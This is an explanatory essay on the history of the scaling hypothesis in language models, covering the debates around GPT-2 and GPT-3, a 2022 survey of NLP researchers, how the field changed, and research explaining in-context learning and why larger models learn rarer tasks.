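In October 2019, *The New Yorker* quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, as saying, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." GPT-2 had come out eight months earlier, and GPT-3 followed seven months later. He was right that the models would improve, but he named no task or model size, so almost any impressive result would have fitted his prediction.

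Sutskever's confidence began before the GPT models. In 2015 remarks quoted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he called it an empirical fact that simple training methods work on large networks, although no theory explained why. But he still didn't know what a network would learn, and in 2017 he was one of the three researchers who were "very surprised" when one trained on product reviews learned to represent sentiment.

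He has since changed his emphasis. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the online publication Transformer, quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic, says he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Its main claim was that clever new methods matter little compared with seven other things: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two techniques for keeping the calculations numerically stable.

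The list fits later events well. Amodei recalls, for example, that language models trained on a narrow range of text did poorly on other kinds, and that they began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad range of web pages. But he says he was also thinking of robotics and game-playing, and the objectives he thought could scale included reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. Someone who accepted the whole document in 2017 would still not have known which objective would produce the first general system.

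This account also comes nine years later, from the head of a company that has bet on the hypothesis, and the dates don't quite fit. Amodei remembers that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that in 2019 and 2020 he and a group of colleagues were among the first to recognise the importance of scale. The two accounts are compatible if he had a general hunch first and more convincing measurements later. He told Patel that even in 2019 he gave the idea only about a 50% chance of being right.

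Amodei says he still holds the same hypothesis, and that models now improve just as steadily with more reinforcement learning. He thinks overall progress has matched his expectations to within a year or two, but isn't sure he would have predicted how far ahead models would get in writing code.

### Gwern's essay

In the months after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote a long defence of scale, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern defined the strong form of the hypothesis roughly as the claim that once researchers have a network design that can grow, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the training data.

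Gwern wrote the essay after GPT-3 and admitted that the result had surprised him. Earlier large models, including T5 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, had made him think that the gains were already shrinking. He had expected that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. When he first became interested in AI, he had also been highly sceptical of people who believed in scale, and he now wrote, "I was wrong and they were right."

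Gwern then asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of." He gave the same answer about whether anyone knew what even larger models would learn.

He predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful, but that few organisations would change their research plans, much less start an arms race. The second prediction looked right for a while, since five months after GPT-3 no other group had built a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG. But in his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that Google and DeepMind were making scale a priority. He has kept editing the original essay, which contains a note from October 2025, so not all of it is evidence of what he thought in 2020.

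### Who gets remembered for being right

Gwern credited a few people with foreseeing it, including Sutskever, Amodei and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec predicted that computers powerful enough to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s. He gave dates and figures for the price of hardware, but no indication that the software would be a text predictor.

Lists like this also leave out researchers who were equally confident in other approaches. Suppose 200 researchers had each staked their careers on one of 20 approaches, chosen at random, with ten researchers on each. Whichever approach succeeded, its ten backers would look far-sighted, and interviewers would seek them out instead of the other 190. In their first interview, in 2023, Patel introduced Amodei as one of the very few people who had "seen scaling coming for years".

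Some people had good reasons for their confidence. Andrew Ng recalls in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* that a diagram persuaded him to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Two of his colleagues had plotted the performance of a range of models against their size, and the larger versions did better. Ng presented the diagram in 2010, so his memory is not the only evidence for his account.

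Even people with good reasons to believe in scale did not necessarily expect text prediction to succeed. In an interview that Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that neural networks had lacked "a lot of supervised data and a lot of compute", along with the conviction that combining them would work. Because this view emphasized supervised data, it would have supported labelled multitask learning just as well.

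Hindsight affects doubters too. In his follow-up, Gwern complained that people now dismissed the gains from scale as "boringly obvious", although many had expected those gains to stop. Documents from the time are therefore more useful than later memories. One example is Socher's 2019 slides, in which he denied that a single unsupervised task could "solve it all".

### Marcus and the list of failures

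Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, used Sutskever's remark about "amazing things" to introduce *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, his January 2020 article in The Gradient. He gave GPT-2 short descriptions of everyday situations and had it continue them. He concluded that it could not follow a simple sequence of events or reliably predict what might happen next. He thought it failed because it had no model of the world its words describe.

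GPT-2's failures could have come from the method or from the size of the model. GPT-3 provided a test, because it was essentially a much larger GPT-2. When other people tried Marcus's prompts on GPT-3, it handled most of them well. In *My Bet*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described a repeating cycle: someone shows that a new model fails at a task and argues that the task requires true intelligence, a larger model then does the task, and critics move on to slightly harder ones.

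Alexander quotes Marcus's reply in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem had gone away. If a wrong answer counts as evidence that a model lacks understanding, a right answer to the same question should count as some evidence that it understands, even though a model can give a right answer without understanding it.

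How people choose the examples also matters. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) presented a new set of failures by the larger model that was, by their own account, not a representative sample. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on the GPT-3-based game AI Dungeon, and left out the ones it answered reasonably. They kept no record of how many they left out, so their results show that GPT-3 could fail badly but not how often it did. Alexander's argument has a similar weakness, because failures that later models fixed make a better story than those that persisted.

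Steven Pinker, another psychologist, replied to Alexander in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples ...*. He doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. Even if it did, he added, this would not show that human language works like GPT or that such models were close to general intelligence. Only the first claim is a forecast that results from larger models could disprove.

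*larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the LessWrong forum written after GPT-3, predicted that people would make "wonderful new things" with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It also predicted that they would get somewhat better at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". The prediction about reasoning now looks wrong. By 2026, according to Transformer, language models could do many long and complicated tasks without human supervision. However, these models are also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they are not a pure test of making GPT-3 larger.

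### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds, such as the letters in a text, and meaning as the relation between the form and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside the text. A text predictor is trained only on form, so in their view no amount of text can teach it that relation.

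They illustrated this with a story. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A "hyperintelligent octopus" taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can keep up ordinary conversation because it has seen many similar messages. Then a bear attacks the person at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice.

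Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about these years. Bender told the magazine that she and Koller had hoped their paper would end a recurring argument on Twitter. "It did not put an end to it," she said. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, wrote a reply as long as a paper.

If meaning is a relation to something outside the text, a model trained only on text plausibly lacks part of it. It doesn't follow that the model will fail at practical questions about bears and sticks. The octopus learned only from two people's messages, whereas GPT-3 learned from a large part of the public web, which contains plenty of advice on such questions.

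When Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, got access to GPT-3 in 2020, he planned to give it logic questions and show his research group that it was only a "party trick". After several attempts he had to tell them that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, found GPT-2 useless as a source of everyday knowledge, but found that about two thirds of GPT-3's output was good.

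Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still deny that GPT-3 understood anything, because their conclusion was about meaning, not test scores. Many later models also learn from images, so the argument applies to them less directly. Bender had not changed her mind by 2025, when she told Quanta that the field had shifted enormously towards using chatbots for whole tasks and that she believed this was "a dead end".

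LeCun, who had expected prediction to supply most of what a machine learns, also remains sceptical of language models. According to Transformer, he said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling them would not lead to human-level AI. His alternative predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of individual words or pixels. It is another attempt to solve the problem of blurred video predictions, which he described in 2017.

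### What researchers believed in 2022

A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, is a better guide to what ordinary researchers thought than famous statements are. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before ChatGPT, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

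Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The statement about scale, which was deliberately strong, was that existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field, given the computing power and data that could become available this century. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would, the largest gap in the survey.

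| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

Half of respondents thought that representations based on linguistic theory, such as grammatical structure, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Here respondents made the opposite mistake, underestimating how common both views were. Judging by these answers, far fewer researchers accepted Sutton's "bitter lesson" than respondents believed. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of scale did not represent the views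 of the field.

Some of the gap may come from the way people guessed. They chose from five ranges, and someone with no idea would probably choose the middle one, 40–60%. That would pull the average towards 50%, well above the true figure of 17%.

The sample was also small and uneven. The results cover only the 327 of 480 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the researchers who met that standard. Americans were 58% of the sample, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and more respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter than any other way.

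Many of the other 83% may have expected large gains from scale without expecting it to solve everything, so what followed need not have surprised them. Indeed, 57% of respondents agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. But at least some researchers were dismissive. Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that when he read the survey at a conference, before ChatGPT came out, he thought the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence were "completely crazy".

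### Abandoned projects

Researchers' daily work had begun to change before ChatGPT. Michael recalled that researchers dropped a great many projects when BERT appeared in 2018. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 and counted citations. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited the BERT paper. Only two other papers, the one that introduced the transformer and one on word vectors, had ever been cited by more than 20% of a year's papers.

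Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years, and described his reaction as a "career-existential crisis".

ChatGPT had the same effect on many more people. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. At a major conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the field's last conference. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Dugan knew of nobody who quit, but saw students lose interest as their research came to consist of applying a language model.

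Most of these accounts come from people who stayed in research and did well. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, and acknowledged that they had missed those who left early. The academics they interviewed all worked at major research universities, mostly in North America. People whose careers ended when their topic became obsolete are probably missing from both sets of interviews, which may make the change look less harmful than it was.

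### Computing power and the move to industry

Shared models and software made it much easier to start doing research. One interviewee said new students used to need six months before they could do useful work and now needed a few weeks. Others had once spent about 90% of their time rewriting code for methods from other people's papers. But researchers who start from a finished model have no say in how its developers built it. Some found that bugs in shared tools had invalidated published results.

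Few universities could afford to train the largest models. One interviewee compared such a model to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because only a few organisations can build one but the whole field depends on the results. But the collider is a public project, while OpenAI kept GPT-3 private. Researchers had to pay to use it and could not inspect its weights or training text. Some researchers dismissed experiments on it as "API science", after the interface through which OpenAI sold access, because no one could reproduce them properly. Others replied that they had to study the best models available.

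Some researchers responded by building open models. In 2024 the Allen Institute released OLMo, a language model that outsiders could study in full. Many researchers moved to companies instead. Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE and ran the survey with Michael, left New York University for Anthropic, and Michael went to the data company Scale AI. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, managers dismissed some researchers soon after ChatGPT appeared and told the rest to work on either pretraining or post-training. Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, said that until then people had mostly chosen their own research.

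These moves also affected scientific debate. Tal Linzen, a linguist at New York University who also works at Google, found it confusing to pretend that a discussion was purely scientific when some participants had a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion.

### New benchmarks and new questions

For a time, Bowman's job was to check the results that people submitted to GLUE's public ranking. He noticed that more and more of the improvements came from old or simple ideas applied at larger scale. He remembers that most of his colleagues assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs.

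Researchers responded to the rapid progress by making harder benchmarks, which models then mastered faster. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said the field had spent about 20 years improving part-of-speech tagging, whereas models now "solved" many new benchmarks within a few years or even months. When pressed, most interviewees said that a model could solve a benchmark but rarely, if ever, the problem behind it.

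Some researchers stopped making benchmarks. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, considered building another after GPT-3 but decided it would be "product testing for free". Others began to study the models, using prompts much as a psychologist uses questions. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, worried that researchers in the field were becoming "LLM-ologists", because those who cannot see a model's training data can't tell whether it worked out an answer or reproduced one from that data.

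Researchers still disagree about how deep the change was. Potts, who had spent years on sentiment classification, said the field now treats such questions as peripheral because almost everyone works on generating text. Rogers pointed out that the basic idea of learning from large amounts of text and applying the result elsewhere goes back at least to the word vectors of 2013. For Linzen, the surprise was how people use the models. He said that five or ten years earlier he would never have expected that someone could type an instruction into a language model and get a continuation that did what they asked.

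## Since 2021: explanations of why predicting text teaches many tasks

GPT-3 could perform many tasks from a prompt, but Brown and colleagues did not know how it used the examples in the prompt, or why the largest model could do things the smaller ones could not. From 2021, researchers proposed answers to both questions. They tested these answers mostly on small networks and on data they had designed.

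### Many tasks in one objective

A network that learns to predict the next token in a broad collection of text is training on several tasks at once, all with the same loss. After "48 + 76 =", the next token is the answer to a sum. When a page gives an English sentence and then its French version, predicting the French words means translating. A good prediction of the murderer's name in a detective story depends on clues from the whole book. Predicting the code that follows a comment such as "sort the names by length" takes some skill at programming.

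In *Intuitions on language models*, slides from a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Wei calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" and puts the number of tasks in the millions. One of his examples is predicting the missing word in a story where someone standing in a kitchen leaves "the ___", which tests spatial reasoning. Many tokens don't belong to any task that a person would think to set. For example, in Wikipedia's article on Joe Biden, "Biden married Neilia Hunter" is followed by a comma, then "a", then "student", which Wei labels "comma prediction", "grammar" and "impossible?".

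decaNLP specified ten tasks and how often to train on each. In ordinary text, how often each task comes up depends on what people write, and the frequencies are very unequal. Wei illustrates this with invented weights, in which grammar counts for 0.001 of a model's overall accuracy, mathematics for 0.0001 and sentiment analysis for 0.000001.

Describing text prediction as multitask learning, as Radford and colleagues did more formally for GPT-2, doesn't explain why it works. Training on mixtures of labelled datasets also covered many tasks, but it often led to negative transfer, where learning one task hurts performance on another. The description also doesn't explain in-context learning, because web pages seldom look like a prompt with solved examples.

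### Inferring the kind of document

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography and a recipe each follow their own pattern, so a network can predict the rest of a document better if it infers the type from the first few lines. It can infer the task from solved examples in a prompt in the same way.

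Xie and colleagues call the hidden topic or pattern of a document its concept. The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last term follows Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of concepts that make the prompt likely and lowers the probability of the others. In one example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was".

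Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation. Suppose one in five lists in the training text gave people's nationalities and the rest gave their occupations. Each example in the prompt has a probability of 0.5 in a nationality list and 0.05 in an occupation list, so each one multiplies the odds of a nationality list by ten. The odds start at 1 to 4, then rise to 10 to 4 after Einstein and 100 to 4 after Gandhi. Suppose also that "Polish" follows "Marie Curie was" with a probability of 0.6 in a nationality list and 0.02 in an occupation list, and that these figures are reversed for "physicist".

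| Examples in the prompt | Nationality list | "Polish" | "physicist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Einstein | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Einstein and Gandhi | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

After examples that give people's nationalities, the model's most likely answer about Curie changes from "physicist" to "Polish", although its weights stay the same. The model already had both facts, and the examples made one of them relevant. This could explain why examples with wrong answers sometimes help, since "Albert Einstein was Indian" still suggests a list of nationalities.

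However, a prompt joins examples in ways that natural documents rarely do. In a biography, "German" might come before "physicist" but hardly ever before "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor will still find the right concept, given enough examples, if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. Longer examples should therefore help, because they contain more natural text for each join.

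To test this on real networks, they generated 1,000 artificial documents, totalling about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Each concept was a different set of probabilities for what comes next. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents became more accurate as the number and length of the examples in the prompt increased. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept, when they contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens in random order, and when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training documents.

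The failure on new concepts makes it hard for this account to fully explain GPT-3, which was much better at removing random symbols from words when given examples. Either its training text contained something similar, or it can do more than choose among familiar patterns.

Language models also depart from Bayes' rule. Reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points, and GPT-3 is similarly sensitive. A Bayesian learner that treated the examples as independent would give the same answer in any order. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later studies in which transformers behaved much like Bayesian predictors. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models fail a test that any Bayesian learner should pass when the order of the data doesn't matter. If such a learner extends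 a sequence with its own predictions, its expectations should not drift in any direction on average. Bayes' rule may be a fair approximation of what language models do with a prompt, but it isn't an exact description.

### Rare items that come in clusters

A surname such as "Dursley" is very rare in English but appears repeatedly in a chapter about the Dursleys. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that such clustering, which they call burstiness, leads networks to learn from context. They tested the idea on images of handwritten characters so that they could control how often each one appeared.

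Each training sequence had eight images of characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. The images came from a collection of 1,623 characters from various alphabets. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. If the ninth character had already appeared among the first eight, the network could also copy its label from there. To measure in-context learning, the researchers used two characters that the network had never seen and labelled them 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so memorised labels could not help.

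In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. The more of these sequences the training data contained, the better the transformer did on new characters and the worse it recalled the labels from training. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects. In-context learning also improved when a character's label varied between sequences and the handwriting varied more. All these changes make labels harder to memorise, but copying them from the context still works.

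Large language models do both, since they remember facts and also learn from prompts. Chan and colleagues got this combination by making some characters much more common than others, according to the formula

frequency of a character ∝ 1 / rank^α

where the most common character has rank 1. With α at zero, all the characters were equally common, and the network learned from context but memorised nothing. As α rose, it memorised the common characters and gradually lost the ability to learn from context. When α was 1, it did both well. Word frequencies in many languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup.

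The network design mattered too. Trained on the same data, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks never did better than chance on new characters. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, LSTMs had done better than transformers. In one setting, an LSTM scored 96%, while a transformer of similar size scored 60% and one about four times as large scored 85%. Xie and colleagues suggested that this was because LSTMs resemble the process that generated their artificial text. The two experiments probably also tested different skills. An LSTM can keep track of a document's topic in its running memory, while matching a new image with an earlier one is closer to what attention does.

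Chan and colleagues' network labelled characters it had never seen, so in-context learning can be more than recognising a task from training. But the experiment was very different from language modelling, because the network was trained to predict only the final label of each sequence.

### Heads that copy earlier patterns

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), looked for the mechanism inside language models. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention calculations, called heads. The team studied a type they call an induction head, which finds an earlier appearance of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

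This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again. A head in the earlier layer has added information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs". The induction head, in the later layer, uses that information to locate "Dursley" and makes it more likely as the next token. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

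Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that perplexity was about a third lower at the later token. The rise happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for large models was only 1% to 2% of the way through. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss fell unusually fast. Models with a single layer, which can't form induction heads, showed little improvement.

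The researchers also compared predictions before and after the change on the opening of a Harry Potter book. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", a mistake that copying would produce because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The timing could still be a coincidence or have a common cause, such as the network learning to combine its layers in general. So the researchers changed the transformer to let each head mix information about a token with information about the one before it, which meant an induction head needed only one layer. If these heads caused the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. Both happened. When the researchers switched off induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context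 learning disappeared.

They did not do this for their largest models and described that part of the evidence as correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an experiment on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using artificial sequences of tokens. With their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads are therefore necessary for some in-context learning in models of ordinary design, although artificial sequences with repeated patterns should depend on them most.

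Translation or sentiment analysis from a few examples needs more than copying. Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar heads match related rather than identical tokens, and found some that appeared to do so. But after induction heads formed, their measure of in-context learning stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. In GPT-3's experiments, larger models benefited much more from examples, so something besides the formation of induction heads must account for that growth.

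*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when induction heads form during training. In a simplified transformer trained on a very small copying task, the training time before an induction head formed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple that time.

### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

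Wei guessed in his slides that a small language model has to be selective about which facts it memorises, while a large one can also store rare facts. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) developed and tested a theory of this kind in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They argue that a small model can fail to learn a rare task even with unlimited data and enough weights to perform it, because training on common tasks keeps overwriting what the model learned about the rare one.

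The theory starts with a simplified network that learns a mixture of unrelated tasks. Each task depends on several features, and each feature has a utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to the task

A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one makes up 5%, and each task's features have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

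| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 0.059 | 0.003 |

Consider a network trained on two tasks, one common and one rare. If it has room for only four features, it will use all four on the common task and learn nothing about the rare one, even though the fourth feature is only a minor refinement. With room for a fifth, it will also learn the rare task's most important feature. The GPT-2 paper's argument did not specify which tasks a network would fail to learn if it was too small to learn them all. Under this explanation, they are the tasks that are rare or depend on many features.

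Examples of the rare task change a small network only briefly, because the network still makes errors on the common task, and correcting them pushes the weights back. A larger network learns the common task well enough that these corrections become small, so what it learned from one rare example can survive until the next. In their simplified setting, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for many steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks forgot most of the task between these batches, while wide ones built on what they had kept. Only the wider networks learned a task that made up 0.25% of the data.

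To check this in language models, they trained five versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which the researchers inserted two artificial tasks. Each example consisted of two tokens from a random set of 100, followed by an answer. Because the set was random, the ordinary text would not help the models learn the tasks. In the comparison task, the tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare their positions. In modular addition, the tokens stood for numbers that the model had to add, with the total starting again from zero when it reached a fixed limit, as on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half of them for testing.

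The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch of training data to one per ten batches. Huang and colleagues also give the range as 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The first range spans a factor of 10,000 and the second a factor of more than 300,000, so the exact limits are uncertain.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies in the training data and could answer the test examples, so they had not just memorised the training examples. Only the larger models generalised on modular addition, and only when the task was relatively common. They first memorised the training examples and then improved suddenly on new ones, a pattern known as grokking.

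Two further results support the explanation based on forgetting. When the researchers spaced the same number of comparison examples further apart, the models learned the task less well. The researchers also measured how closely each training step's change to the relevant part of the network matched the direction that would improve the comparison task. On a scale where 1 is exactly the right direction and 0 is unrelated, ordinary text scored about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with wide variation from step to step, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. So ordinary text kept disturbing what the smaller model had learned of the task but hardly affected the larger one.

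These were short artificial tasks in models far smaller than GPT-3. The simplified theory also assumes that the tasks have no features in common, so learning one can never help with another. Real tasks in text overlap a good deal. For example, a model that has learned French from novels needs fewer examples of French recipes. Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several compatible reasons why size matters. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* mentions another, from an MIT team, which relates the benefits of size to how networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

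The theory also implies that developers can teach a small model a rare skill by adding more examples of it to the training text. This may be cheaper than training a larger model, but developers have to know which skill they want.

### Whether self-supervision or text is responsible

Predicting text differs from training on labelled tasks in that the targets come from the data itself and the data is text. Either difference could explain why language models became general.

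Chan and colleagues' networks learned to do in-context learning from labelled images, which suggests that self-supervision isn't essential for it. Whether they learned it depended on how the examples were distributed. Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which pretraining on text helped a network that later learned from recorded games or movements, while pretraining on images did not. They suggest that the uneven, clustered distribution of language might explain the difference, but they did not test this.

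Another advantage of text is that both a task's description and its result can be written in it. An ordinary photograph of a street doesn't come with a request to outline the cars and a second copy with the outlines drawn. A network trained only on photographs might learn a lot about cars, but a user would have no obvious way to ask it for the outlines.

Video models that accept written instructions avoid this problem. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's video generator, Veo 3. They gave it a first frame and an instruction, such as to make each object a different flat colour, and judged the eight-second video it produced. The 62 tasks included removing blur, editing pictures and simulating the use of tools. Veo 3 succeeded at least some of the time on a wide variety of tasks that they say it had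 not been trained for. They expect video models to replace most specialised vision systems once the models are cheap and reliable enough.

Veo 3 is not reliable yet. It scored 0.77 on tracing the edges in photographs, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system, although it lost some points for tracing leaves that the human annotators had skipped. It solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. But a maze counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and the mazes equally hard, succeeding one time in seven would be enough to reach 78%. The edge-tracing score is also the best of ten attempts, and someone using Veo 3 on a new image wouldn't know which attempt to choose. Results also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On one test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best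 and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points.

Some of Veo 3's ability may also come from text. Google's system passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the image alone, but it did better than Veo 3 on the small mazes when they were written out in text characters.

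Veo 3 is good evidence that a network can learn many visual tasks by predicting something other than text. But it could follow written instructions only because its developers had connected video to language, so it doesn't show what a network can learn from video alone. Self-supervision probably matters mainly because it lets a network train on far more varied data than people could label. That data also has to contain many tasks and some indication of which one comes next, and text has both.

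### Predictions and explanations after the fact

All these accounts came after GPT-3, so none of them predicted that in-context learning would appear or that larger models would do more. Wei's description of text prediction as multitask learning makes sense of existing results, and his slides include no new test of it.

Xie and colleagues also set out to explain something already known, but their theory implied that longer examples would help. Their experiments could have contradicted this prediction, but supported it. However, the researchers had generated the training text to fit the theory, so the result is better evidence that networks can behave this way than that GPT-3 does. Chan and colleagues took a greater risk, because they started from properties of language and predicted what would happen when they gave those properties to images. They were surprised that more varied handwriting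 helped.

Olsson and colleagues first noticed, without having predicted it, that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. Their prediction about one-layer models did test their explanation, because such models had never shown the improvement before. Huang and colleagues tested their theory furthest from its original setting. They developed it on a simplified network and tested it on language models trained on ordinary text.

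Their theory comes closest to predicting which abilities a larger model will gain, but to use it, one would need to know how often a task occurs in the training text. Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks because they could not easily count natural ones. Addition, for example, appears in receipts, homework, football scores and many other places, and nobody knows which of them help a model learn to add.

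## From 2021: multitask training returns on top of pretraining

Raffel and colleagues found in 2019 that adding labelled tasks to T5's pretraining made no clear difference after fine-tuning. In 2021 three research groups trained models on many more tasks, after pretraining instead of during it. This time multitask learning helped, even on kinds of tasks that were not in the training mixture.

### How many tasks it takes

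In *Muppet* (2021), Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT) and BART (which can also write text) each on 46 labelled datasets at once. The 4.8 million examples covered classification, summarising, reading comprehension and common sense.

Tasks with large losses can dominate such a mixture. A model that guesses evenly between two labels has a loss of 0.69, while one that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so summarising would change the weights far more than sentiment analysis. The researchers therefore divided each loss by its value under even guessing:

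scaled loss = loss / log(number of possible outputs)

Both guessing models then have a loss of 1. Each training step also combined 64 small batches from randomly chosen tasks, whereas Collobert and Weston had used one task per step. Aghajanyan and colleagues got worse results when they tried one task per step, or one dataset after another.

The extra stage helped most where labeled examples were scarce. The smaller RoBERTa's score rose from 78.7% to 87.8% on an inference task with 2,490 examples, but only from 87.6% to 88.1% on a much larger one. BART's score for choosing a sensible ending to a passage fell from 84.1% to 75.9%, although the researchers called the gains consistent.

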